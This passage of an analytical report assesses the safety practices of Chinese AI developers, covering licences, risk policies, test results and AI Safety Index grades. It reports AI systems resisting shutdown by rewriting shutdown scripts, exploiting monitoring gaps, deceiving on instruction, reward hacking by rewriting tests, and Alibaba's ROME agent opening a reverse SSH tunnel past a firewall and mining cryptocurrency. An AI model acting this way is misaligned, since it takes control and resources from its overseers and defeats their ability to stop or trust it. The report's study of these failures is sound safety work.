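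The licence for GLM-5.3 also requires a security review for companies that sell access to the model and have, together with their affiliates, more than 10 billion dollars in annual revenue. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu decides what the review covers. The requirement does little to prevent misuse, since a small criminal group would not need a review. It would apply to a large cloud company that competes with Zhipu, so the clause looks at least as useful for business as for safety.

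Zhipu's best argument for releasing the weights is that defenders need them too. 吕 (2026) reports in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* that Zhipu worked with Tsinghua and more than ten security teams to look for flaws in real software. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and began reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases. This work probably made some widely used software safer. But the teams tested other people's code, and their results do not show how easily someone could use GLM-5.3 to attack it.

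Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, drew the opposite conclusion, warning that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He has a commercial interest in closed models, as Zhipu does in open ones.

Zhipu partly passes the third test, evidence that a safety result changed a decision. It delayed releasing a model's weights because of the model's hacking ability, and it explained this publicly. But its precautions were too narrow, because SaferAI's results gave it reason to look closely at biology as well, and it cited only hacking for the delay.

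### How much Tsinghua seems to matter

Tang's letter shares some of the scientists' concerns and language, but Zhipu has not said in advance what it would do if a model proved dangerous, which was the main thing Yao, Zhang and Xue asked of companies in *Science*. Closeness to the scientists is probably not enough to make a company publish such a commitment. Zhipu has not done so even though it had also promised to, has staff who can write about thresholds, and is more open with outside reviewers than DeepSeek or Alibaba.

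Anthropic's example and commercial and political pressures are more likely reasons for the delay of GLM-5.3 than Zhipu's ties to Tsinghua. Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos to vetted partners, and Baptista and Chen note that Zhipu's announcement echoed the language of that scheme. Zhipu was also trying to win over Western developers, and the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open-weight models. The company therefore had reasons to look careful about hacking regardless of its founder's colleagues' views on extinction.

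Tsinghua may still have helped in ways that are hard to see from outside. Tang believes that safety and capability must advance together, which presumably makes him easier to persuade than a founder who thinks catastrophic risk is a fantasy. But he also believes that frontier AI should be open to everyone and that no small group should be able to take it away. If a future GLM model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, he would have to choose between those beliefs, and Zhipu has not said publicly which it would put first.

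## DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

DeepSeek and Moonshot are less closely tied to the worried scientists than Zhipu is. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University and made his money in computer-driven trading. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua under Zhipu's Tang Jie, but his company has signed neither the Seoul Commitments nor the Chinese industry commitments. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a document that comes closer to a safety framework than anything from Zhipu, but it was gone from DeepSeek's website a day later.

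Both companies publish the weights of very capable models, so their pre-release tests matter more than those of a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

### DeepSeek's tests of R1

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025 and described its safety tests in a paper that *Nature* published that September. The tests included public benchmarks on bias and harmful requests, a set of DeepSeek's own questions, prompts in about 50 languages, and jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that adding the company's filtering system made the model safer. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks could draw out dangerous content and that users could weaken the model's protections by retraining it.

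These tests measured how readily R1 answered, not how much it could help a novice make a weapon, how well it could hack, or whether it would resist human control. The better result also depended on a filter that people who download the weights do not get.

DeepSeek may have done more safety work in private. In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and date are not public. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, contrasted DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk reports partly to help with fundraising. If the evaluation took place, nobody outside the company can check the results or learn from them.

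DeepSeek also ignored the AI Safety Index survey, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave it an F, down from a D. Of the nine companies, only the French company Mistral scored lower than DeepSeek's 0.47 out of 4.3. The institute stopped collecting evidence six months before DeepSeek's December policy, so the grade is now partly out of date.

By autumn DeepSeek was working on a problem closer to loss of control. In October Concordia AI's newsletter covered how the company reduces reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task properly. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might rewrite the tests so that the faulty version passes. Such an agent is pursuing something other than what its developers want. But customers won't pay for a coding agent that fakes its results, so DeepSeek would have reason to work on this even if it did not worry about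 catastrophe.

### Tests of whether the model accepts shutdown

A Chinese AI safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model for loss-of-control risks and found that it had stronger safety controls than its predecessors, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). But the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it and exploit gaps in how it was monitored. On long tasks, it could also follow instructions to deceive.

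DeepSeek then commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). Concordia AI published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12 per cent with them.

The higher figure is the relevant one for anyone who runs downloaded weights without adding guardrails. An agent may remove a shutdown script simply to finish a task, so neither figure shows that the model wants to survive, but the agent is just as hard to stop whatever the reason.

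DeepSeek paid for this independent test and let the results become public. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had not commissioned independent testing, but it was answering a question about tests before release. If the suffix in V4-Pro-0813 is a date, as in earlier DeepSeek model names, Concordia AI's results came out more than three months after the model.

### The risk policy of December 2026

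The 12-page policy summary covers four dangers that go well beyond content safety: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek counts self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes among the warning behaviours.

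DeepSeek plans to assess what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that a model able to deceive people poses a different risk if it has no inclination to do so. This distinction is useful for a model on DeepSeek's servers, but a user with the weights can retrain the model and change its inclinations.

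DeepSeek then places the model at one of three levels in each risk area by comparing it with other companies' models:

| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard evaluation |
| L2 | At least level with the strongest open-weight model, but behind the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards that preferably last after release, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
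| L3 | Level with or ahead of the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing an internally recorded safety margin, and approval by the committee |

A model's highest level in any one area determines its level, so a model with mediocre overall scores could still face the strictest conditions because of its knowledge of biology. DeepSeek also approves online service and open release separately, so it could sell access to an L3 model without releasing the weights.

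These levels are a kind of threshold, but they move when competitors release new models. Suppose DeepSeek measured hacking with ExploitBench, on which Zhipu reported 54 per cent for its open-weight GLM-5.3 and 78 per cent for Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. If those were the strongest open-weight and closed models, a DeepSeek model that scored 60 per cent would be at L2. If another company then released an open-weight model that scored 70 per cent, the DeepSeek model would drop to L1 and no longer need a red-line analysis, even though it would be just as good at hacking.

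DeepSeek could argue that its model adds little danger once a stronger one is freely available. This is reasonable for a single release, but less so if several companies rely on it in turn. According to 程, DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which partly addresses the problem. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins, so outsiders won't be able to see how much weight the cumulative figure gets.

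The requirement to test models without guardrails is probably the most valuable part. It applies to every model that DeepSeek plans to release openly, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The test removes the filters on DeepSeek's servers, so the tested model is closer to what a downloader would have. A month earlier, Zhipu and Concordia AI had recommended also retraining the model to remove its built-in refusals, but press accounts of DeepSeek's test do not mention this step. A determined attacker would take it, so DeepSeek's tests could still underestimate the danger.

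The policy applies to open weights and to web and API services. DeepSeek also intends to assess models at important points in training, but the policy doesn't cover how its own staff use unreleased models, so the release rules would not help if an agent first escaped control inside the company.

An ethics committee of at least seven people supervises all this. Its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. That separation is sensible, but the committee that makes the final decision includes people responsible for the product.

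### Where the policy came from, and its removal

DeepSeek based its red lines on the second edition of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the nonprofit Concordia AI. This is the clearest known case of a company using the laboratory's work to make decisions about its own models. Some of the red lines also resemble those in the Beijing statement that Yao signed in March 2024. So the scientists' ideas reached DeepSeek, apparently through the two organizations, which had turned them into a procedure.

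European law may have contributed to DeepSeek's policy. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice for these models lists nearly the same four dangers as DeepSeek does. A company with European users would have a reason to write a policy in these terms even without Yao's influence. According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek itself explained the policy by citing research suggesting that frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm.

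观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website and used copies that social media users had saved. Its report gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek might have been correcting a mistake, answering worries that it was abandoning open source, or responding to an official. The next day, ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current. Until DeepSeek restores the document or explains its absence, outsiders can't be sure that the company considers itself bound by it.

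### What DeepSeek's leaders say

Liang could enforce the policy more easily than most founders because he kept full voting control when he took outside investment. He has said little in public about AI risk. Feng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that remarks leaked in July 2026 show Liang pursuing an ultimate goal in AI rather than short-term gains. Someone with that attitude might find it easier to delay a profitable release, but might also be reluctant to slow down research.

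One of his researchers, Chen Deli, has been more open. He told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to threaten many jobs within five to ten years and to take over most of the remaining work over the following decade, and he thought technology companies should defend the public. This was unusually frank for an employee of a Chinese AI company, but he was talking about mass unemployment, which isn't evidence that he shares Yao's fear of extinction.

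### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Within a day, Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for building web interfaces and become the first Chinese model to lead it, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

During those 11 days, people could use K3 on Moonshot's servers, which gave outsiders a short time to test it. British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

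They also compared its hacking ability with that of other models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of the target in 41 exploit tasks | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 completed the whole simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the network had no active defenders and had been deliberately built with a route for the attack.

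The comparison partly supports Moonshot's decision, because K3 was well behind the strongest closed models. But K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at it a month earlier. Under DeepSeek's later policy, K3 would probably have been at L2, which would have required a red-line analysis and a committee's approval before release.

The joint assessment covered only cyber capabilities, and only some of those, because of how Moonshot hosted the model. It provides no evidence about biological weapons or loss of control.

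Moonshot released the weights as promised, with a 47-page technical report, according to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Because the report came out with the weights, nobody outside the company could use it to object before the release became irreversible. The licence places commercial obligations on companies that sell access to the model. Like Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3, it does more to protect the developer's revenue than the public.

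Chinese officials allowed the release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that they did not consider the open distribution of K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2 an unacceptable risk. President Xi had praised open-source AI in Shanghai the day after K3's launch, which would have made it awkward to stop China's most celebrated open model.

### What prompted the limits on hacking

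Three months later Moonshot was more careful. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cybersecurity-related data from the training material and from the environments where the model practised tasks. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to a Reuters report carried by KSEV Radio.

In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 per cent. A version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site that summarised Reuters' report. The measures therefore doubled the failure rate, but the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

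Its method suits open weights, because a model that never learned certain techniques lacks them wherever it runs, at least until someone retrains it.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish open weights that would extend the absolute limit of AI's cyber capabilities. If "absolute" includes closed models, the promise is weak, because Moonshot could keep it while releasing the world's best open hacking model, as long as a closed American model was better. DeepSeek's policy is stricter on this point because it requires extra checks as soon as a model matches the best open one.

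Moonshot's reasons for acting are not publicly known. Foreign scrutiny is the most plausible outside cause. The British and American testers had criticised K3's safeguards on this subject, and in July the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Moonshot would have had time to change its training data between the July assessment and the October launch.

Regulators may also have influenced Moonshot. Beijing proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology a week before the announcement. Moonshot must have filtered its data before then, so the published proposal can't have caused the change, but the company may have known that regulation was coming. It had also seen Zhipu delay GLM-5.3 in August over the same danger.

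There is less evidence that scientists or customers prompted the measures. Academics discussed the case, and in August a podcast from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), covered the risks of increasingly powerful open models. But the measures dealt only with hacking, whereas Yao and Xue have worried most about loss of control. Customers want a model that writes good code, and Moonshot said it had preserved general programming skills, which suggests it was trying to keep customers happy rather than responding to demands from them for safety.

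### The argument over open weights

DeepSeek describes itself as a research team exploring artificial general intelligence with "an open-source approach". In its December policy, it justifies this approach by saying that open weights speed up research and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. It says they also let users keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model for defence, and avoid depending on a single supplier.

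Researchers can test an open model for dangerous behaviour without the company's permission, and can repeat each other's results. Moonshot also argues that open models let more organisations look for flaws in their own software. For example, a hospital that can't send its code to an American or Chinese server could still check it with an open model.

The companies also have commercial reasons, which they have less cause to emphasise. An analyst quoted in Scientific American points out that US export controls leave Chinese laboratories short of advanced chips. If Moonshot can't serve everyone who wants K3, it can still gain influence by letting other companies run it, while continuing to sell its own subscriptions. The Chinese government's support has also helped, but Meinhardt and colleagues warn that this support may not last and that the business models are still unproven.

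Foreign users also benefit. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues against a British ban on Chinese open weights because a ban would hurt firms that cannot afford the leading American models. It cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

The main objection, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also raises, is that nobody can recall released weights. Suppose researchers discover three months after release that a model gives substantial help with a nerve agent. A company with a closed model can block those requests the same day and withdraw the model if the block fails. DeepSeek or Moonshot could fix the next version, and Beijing could order Chinese platforms to delete the old one, but neither the companies nor the government could delete a copy on a server in Brazil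 or Germany. DeepSeek has promised to keep monitoring reports about its released models, which would help it learn of the problem sooner but not remove those copies.

K3's size is a partial safeguard. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people would have to use a hosting company, which could check its customers and filter requests. But the users who could do the most damage, well-funded criminal groups and governments, could rent or buy the hardware themselves.

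Much therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the gap is long enough, defenders can use the best closed models to fix software before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute warned in July that defenders have only "a short window to prepare", as Import AI (2026) reports. The argument is also less convincing for biology than for software, because defenders can patch a program in days but may need months or years to develop a vaccine.

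The benefits probably justified releasing models that were clearly weaker than existing ones in every dangerous area, but they don't justify releasing a model without finding out whether that is true of it. Neither company has published results that settle this for biological weapons.

### How the companies do on the three tests

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot clearly meets the staffing criterion. DeepSeek has a safety team, since its members sit on the ethics committee, but no public information shows how large it is or whether anyone works mainly on catastrophic risk. Staffing matters because a committee that approves releases is useful only if someone has tested the models. Moonshot must have used staff time to filter its data, but that doesn't show whether it has a permanent safety team.

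DeepSeek's published safety policy is well ahead of Moonshot's. Its December document serves the purpose of a safety framework by naming dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds and specifying when the company will withhold model weights. However, the thresholds are relative and the document's removal from the website leaves its status in doubt, so DeepSeek earns a qualified pass. Moonshot has published only a single sentence about cyber capabilities.

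Moonshot has a better record than DeepSeek of changing its decisions for safety. It gave up some of K3.1 Pro's performance to make the model less dangerous, and the data it removed will stay out of every downloaded copy. DeepSeek's policy is too new to have changed any known release. The first real evidence of its effect could come from the company's next model card, in which DeepSeek has promised to list the risks it evaluated, summarise the results, and explain why it decided to publish.

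## Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba and ByteDance are much richer than Zhipu, DeepSeek or Moonshot, and both have spent years policing what people post and sell on their platforms. If Chinese companies did little about catastrophic risk mainly because they lacked staff and money, these two should do much more. There is little evidence that they do. Alibaba's security systems detected one of its own agents acting without permission, and its researchers described the incident in unusual detail. But the company has published no dangerous-capability results for its best model, and ByteDance's new "safety" department works mostly on training data.

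### Alibaba's two layers

Alibaba splits its safety work between the team that builds the Qwen models and the group's security team. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index counted this split as a strength. Alibaba has never published a safety framework, but its dedicated safety staff slightly raised its grade in that category.

When someone downloads a Qwen model, the only protections that stay with it are those the Qwen team built in, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. The security team can protect models only on Alibaba's own machines. The Future of Life Institute notes that Alibaba withholds the weights of its strongest model, Qwen 3.5 Max, and releases those of less capable Qwen models without safeguards that resist retraining. So Qwen 3.5 Max can have both kinds of protection, while a downloaded model has only the Qwen team's, which is the weaker of the two.

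It is much less clear what either team knows about the models' dangerous capabilities. The institute found no test results for Qwen 3.5 Max on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous AI research, scheming, or manipulation. It also found no human uplift trial, no outside testing before release, and no public reward scheme for people who report flaws. Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey and may have run tests it has not disclosed.

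The institute nevertheless praised Alibaba for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the institute had found nothing about scheming in Qwen's documents. The praise appears in the Index's section on current harms, which also covers the agent incident, so it probably refers to the paper in which Alibaba's researchers described that incident.

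Outside tests of another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, suggest where Alibaba has put most of its effort. The Index reports these results from May 2026:

| Test | What it measures | Qwen's result |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Handling of requests involving violence, fraud, harassment and similar harms | 0.98 out of 1, the best of eight models |
| AIR-Bench | Refusal of requests that break regulations or company policies | 0.86 out of 1, joint third |
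| MASK | Lying under pressure | 38.5%, fifth best |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Response to hazardous expert-level questions about viruses | 99.5% answered |

The Index labels the virology measure "refusal" but treats lower scores as better, so 99.5 per cent is almost certainly the share of questions that the model answered. The model that was best at refusing ordinary harmful requests therefore answered almost every question that virologists considered dangerous. One likely reason is that a hazardous virology question can read like a routine request for help with a laboratory procedure. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally badly, and the models from DeepSeek and Mistral did slightly worse, so this weakness is not limited to Alibaba or to large platforms.

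Alibaba's coding models also did poorly in a Chinese test. In July 2025, the state testing institute CAICT assessed 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and the rest from Zhipu and DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated only four of the 15 below medium risk, so at least five of the Qwen models were at medium or high risk. CAICT kept most of the detailed results anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check whether Alibaba has fixed the problems.

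### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In 2025, Alibaba researchers were training ROME, an agent with 30 billion parameters, to write software and use tools. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success. ROME was meant to stay inside an isolated sandbox.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the researchers' paper on the project, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The violations included attempts to probe the company's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a badly configured server or an outside hacker.

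But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic occurred when the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent itself had started the actions.

In one case, ROME opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer that the outside computer can use to access the server. Firewalls mainly block connections that start outside, so a tunnel that starts inside can get around them. ROME also used some of the chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

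The researchers called these actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. The term is debatable because an instrumental action serves some goal, and they found that mining did nothing for the assigned tasks. ROME may instead have been copying something in its training data or following instructions hidden in the files it was working on. The researchers ruled out prompts that asked for mining or tunnelling, but they do not report whether they checked those files.

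Whatever the cause, the incident resembles, on a small scale, what the scientists fear. China's official 2024 framework warned that a future AI might acquire outside resources. ROME took computing power for a purpose nobody had approved and opened a channel that could have weakened its developers' control. There is no sign that it tried to copy itself or resist shutdown.

The researchers then changed how they trained the agent. They sorted the problems in their logs into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of human instructions or limits, and behaviour that people could not understand or trust. They also built a system that hides hazards inside ordinary tasks. For example, the quickest way to finish a code-editing task might be to change a protected system file. Other hazards came from malicious instructions in prompts, code repositories and tool descriptions. They produced examples of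 an agent completing such tasks safely and used them for further training. They also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index judged that Alibaba had "properly addressed" the incident. That judgment is a little generous, because the researchers' account omits how often ROME misbehaved, how much computing power it diverted, and how far the new training reduced the problem. An agent that has learned to avoid known traps may also still fail when it meets new ones.

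Alibaba's resources helped, since its firewall detected what the researchers had missed. But the company had that firewall to guard against hackers and careless configurations. It could detect a strange connection to an outside address, but probably not an agent secretly putting a security flaw into the code it was supposed to write. An agent as capable as a good programmer could do a lot of damage without causing any unusual network traffic.

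The researchers deserve credit for publishing an embarrassing incident they could easily have left out. They wrote that current models "remain markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability", and promised a more systematic investigation. Their account is the closest thing to loss-of-control research in the public evidence on Alibaba, and it came from people building an agent. The Index's reviewers otherwise saw little sign of a credible strategy for existential safety at the company.

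### ByteDance's data and safety department

The remit of ByteDance's new department is less promising than its name. The department sits at the top level of the company, alongside Seed, which develops models; Flow, which turns them into products; and the video app Douyin. News of it came out in August 2026, but Cheng reports in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* that ByteDance began putting it together in early June.

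Its head is Adam Wang, whom TechNode calls by his Chinese name, Wang Yinglei. He previously ran TikTok's live-streaming business, once one of the app's biggest sources of revenue, and was TikTok's head of platform responsibility. These jobs gave him experience in making money from users and in protecting them, but neither was about the risks of advanced AI.

The department grew out of a data team that Fu Yue, one of TikTok's founding staff, set up in 2023. That team began with about 100 people and served TikTok and Dola, the overseas version of the Doubao chatbot. It later took over buying and checking training data for Seed. It included engineers, buyers, quality controllers and some security and compliance staff. ByteDance has since merged it with other data teams to form a department of about 1,000 people.

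According to Cheng, the department's main job is to supply data for all of ByteDance's foundation models, and none of its known duties is mainly about safety. If 1 per cent of the department's staff worked on catastrophic risk, that would be about ten people, roughly the minimum size Zhipu gave for its whole product-safety team.

The department may do more safety work than these accounts suggest. ByteDance did not comment on them, and in August it was still settling the department's structure and staffing. Concordia AI, which follows Chinese AI safety closely, called the department "Bytedance's new safety department" in the headline of its 15 October newsletter. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so the department's name is translated as "data and security" in Cheng's article and "data and safety" by TechNode.

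A data department could still do a lot to make models less dangerous. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cybersecurity material from its training data, and ByteDance now has one department that could remove hazardous biology material from the training data for all its models. The published accounts do not mention any such plan. ByteDance also requires individual data projects to calculate their return on investment, which would be hard to do for a project meant to prevent someone from making a pathogen.

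ByteDance's main reason for investing in data seems to be commercial. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would "firmly reject distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Without distillation, ByteDance needs to produce or buy much more data. More than 1,000 people helped evaluate data for its video model Seedance alone, so the company can staff large evaluations when it considers them important. Seed may have researchers working on catastrophic risk, but the accounts of the new department do not describe any.

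### What content moderation teaches a company to look for

A platform's moderators decide whether each video or comment breaks a rule, remove it if it does, and count how many violations got through. They can easily treat each chatbot answer the same way. China's main standard for generative AI encourages this approach through its question banks and banned keywords.

The penalties also encourage companies to focus on the risks that existing rules cover. According to the Future of Life Institute, Chinese companies must register algorithms, label AI-generated content and assess their services before launch. Depending on the law, violations can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, suspension of a service, or removal from app stores. For a company that earns most of its income from a few large apps, a suspension could cost far more than a fine. The institute found no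 binding national rule that explicitly addressed frontier risks as of mid-2026. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor whose interview ChinAI summarises, also notes that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier AI. A company could therefore comply with the rules without testing whether its models would help users with pathogens.

This way of thinking also affects what testers notice. CAICT and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, tested the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 for sensitive content and found it in 6 per cent of cases. Researchers worried about loss of control read the same kind of text for signs that a model may be planning to deceive people.

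ROME's behaviour would have been even harder for a content department to catch, because the agent could open a tunnel or mine cryptocurrency without writing anything offensive. A reviewer who read only its answers could have approved all of them.

Moderation departments have skills that safety teams need. They are used to dealing with people who deliberately get around rules, can take content down quickly, and know whom to call at the regulator. If a customer asked an Alibaba or ByteDance model a long series of questions about making a virus more infectious, experienced moderators might be well placed to spot the pattern and close the account. But they would need biologists to tell them which questions matter, and someone would first have to decide that this was part of their job.

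### Yao's former students at the platforms

Personal ties to the worried scientists seem to have had little effect on this. The best-known example is Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who studied in Andrew Yao's undergraduate programme at Tsinghua and later worked at OpenAI. Although he is well placed to bring his old teacher's concerns into one of China's largest technology companies, he is known for his work on AI agents rather than for warnings about catastrophe. He called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", without the alarm Xue Lan expressed, though this does not show that he dismisses the danger.

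Zhang Ya-Qin's career went in the other direction. He had already left Baidu when he called on companies to spend more on safety, so he no longer controlled any of that spending. A serving head of AI at Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent who made the same request would take a bigger risk, but could also start increasing the spending immediately.

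## How Chinese companies compare with Western ones

None of the five Chinese companies clearly passes all three tests of safety practice, though they fall short in different ways:

| Company | Team working on catastrophic risk | Published policy with thresholds | Decision changed for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | None reported; at least ten staff work on product safety | No, though it helped write advice for other developers | Partly: delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks |
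| DeepSeek | Unknown | Qualified yes: the December 2026 policy, missing from its website by 4 December | None known |
| Moonshot | Unknown | No, only a sentence about cyber capabilities | Yes: kept hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training |
| Alibaba | Unknown; has dedicated safety staff | No | Partly: changed an agent's training after it mined cryptocurrency |
| ByteDance | None known; its new "safety" department mainly supplies training data | No | None known |

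The changes in the last column all concerned hacking or an agent misusing the company's computers. No Chinese company is known to have held back or altered a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic, which has the best grade in the AI Safety Index, publishes far more. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on the risk that the company's models will act against its intentions. The report breaks its argument into eight claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. It also covers how Anthropic reviews models before its staff can use them and how it monitors them once staff do.

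Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of internal system tampering from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its own models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The company also disclosed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, the more capable of which its staff were already using heavily. Anthropic is assessing itself, but outsiders can check and challenge its reasoning. No Chinese company has published anything comparable, and DeepSeek's policy does not cover internal use.

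### The AI Safety Index grades

The July 2026 Index graded nine companies, three of them Chinese, with scores out of 4.3:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | D | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F | D- |
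| Zhipu (China) | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | D- | F | F | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which fits Chinese regulation's emphasis on the content that products give users. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than their own leadership. Zhipu, Alibaba and Meta all got an F on risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities.

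Zhipu scored higher overall than xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, almost entirely because it did better on current harms, so its higher score is less reassuring than it looks. xAI did slightly better on risk assessment and safety frameworks, and the two got the same letter grade in the other three domains. Mistral is a better example than xAI of a Western company that does no better than the Chinese ones on catastrophic risk.

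The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and they took four of the five lowest places. Careless companies may be less likely to answer, but companies that don't answer probably also lose credit for work that outsiders can't see. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey, though other changes at the company may explain the fall.

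Zeng Yi's place on the panel is another possible source of bias. He heads a Beijing safety institute and has a professional interest in how outsiders see Chinese AI safety. He might be generous to Chinese companies for that reason, or strict with them because he worries about extinction. Individual grades are confidential. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them graded Zhipu a full letter too high, its score for that domain would rise by only about 0.14. The effect could be somewhat larger because not every reviewer grades every domain, but it could hardly explain the gap of more than a point between Zhipu and Google DeepMind.

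The institute isn't neutral either. Axios points out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. A company that considers such risks unlikely would object to the domains the institute chose as well as to the grades it gave.

### How often Chinese companies publish safety tests

Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China*, published in July 2026, reviewed ten major Chinese developers. According to Cognitive Revolution's podcast series *Nathan Goes to China*, five of them had recently published a safety evaluation along with a model, but not necessarily for every new model. The host, Nathan Labenz, spent two weeks in China that July and had the impression that large, established companies were more inclined to do safety work than start-ups trying to catch up.

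The record looks much worse when counted by model rather than by company. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the researchers could match published safety results to 31 of the models, only nine of which had a result by launch.

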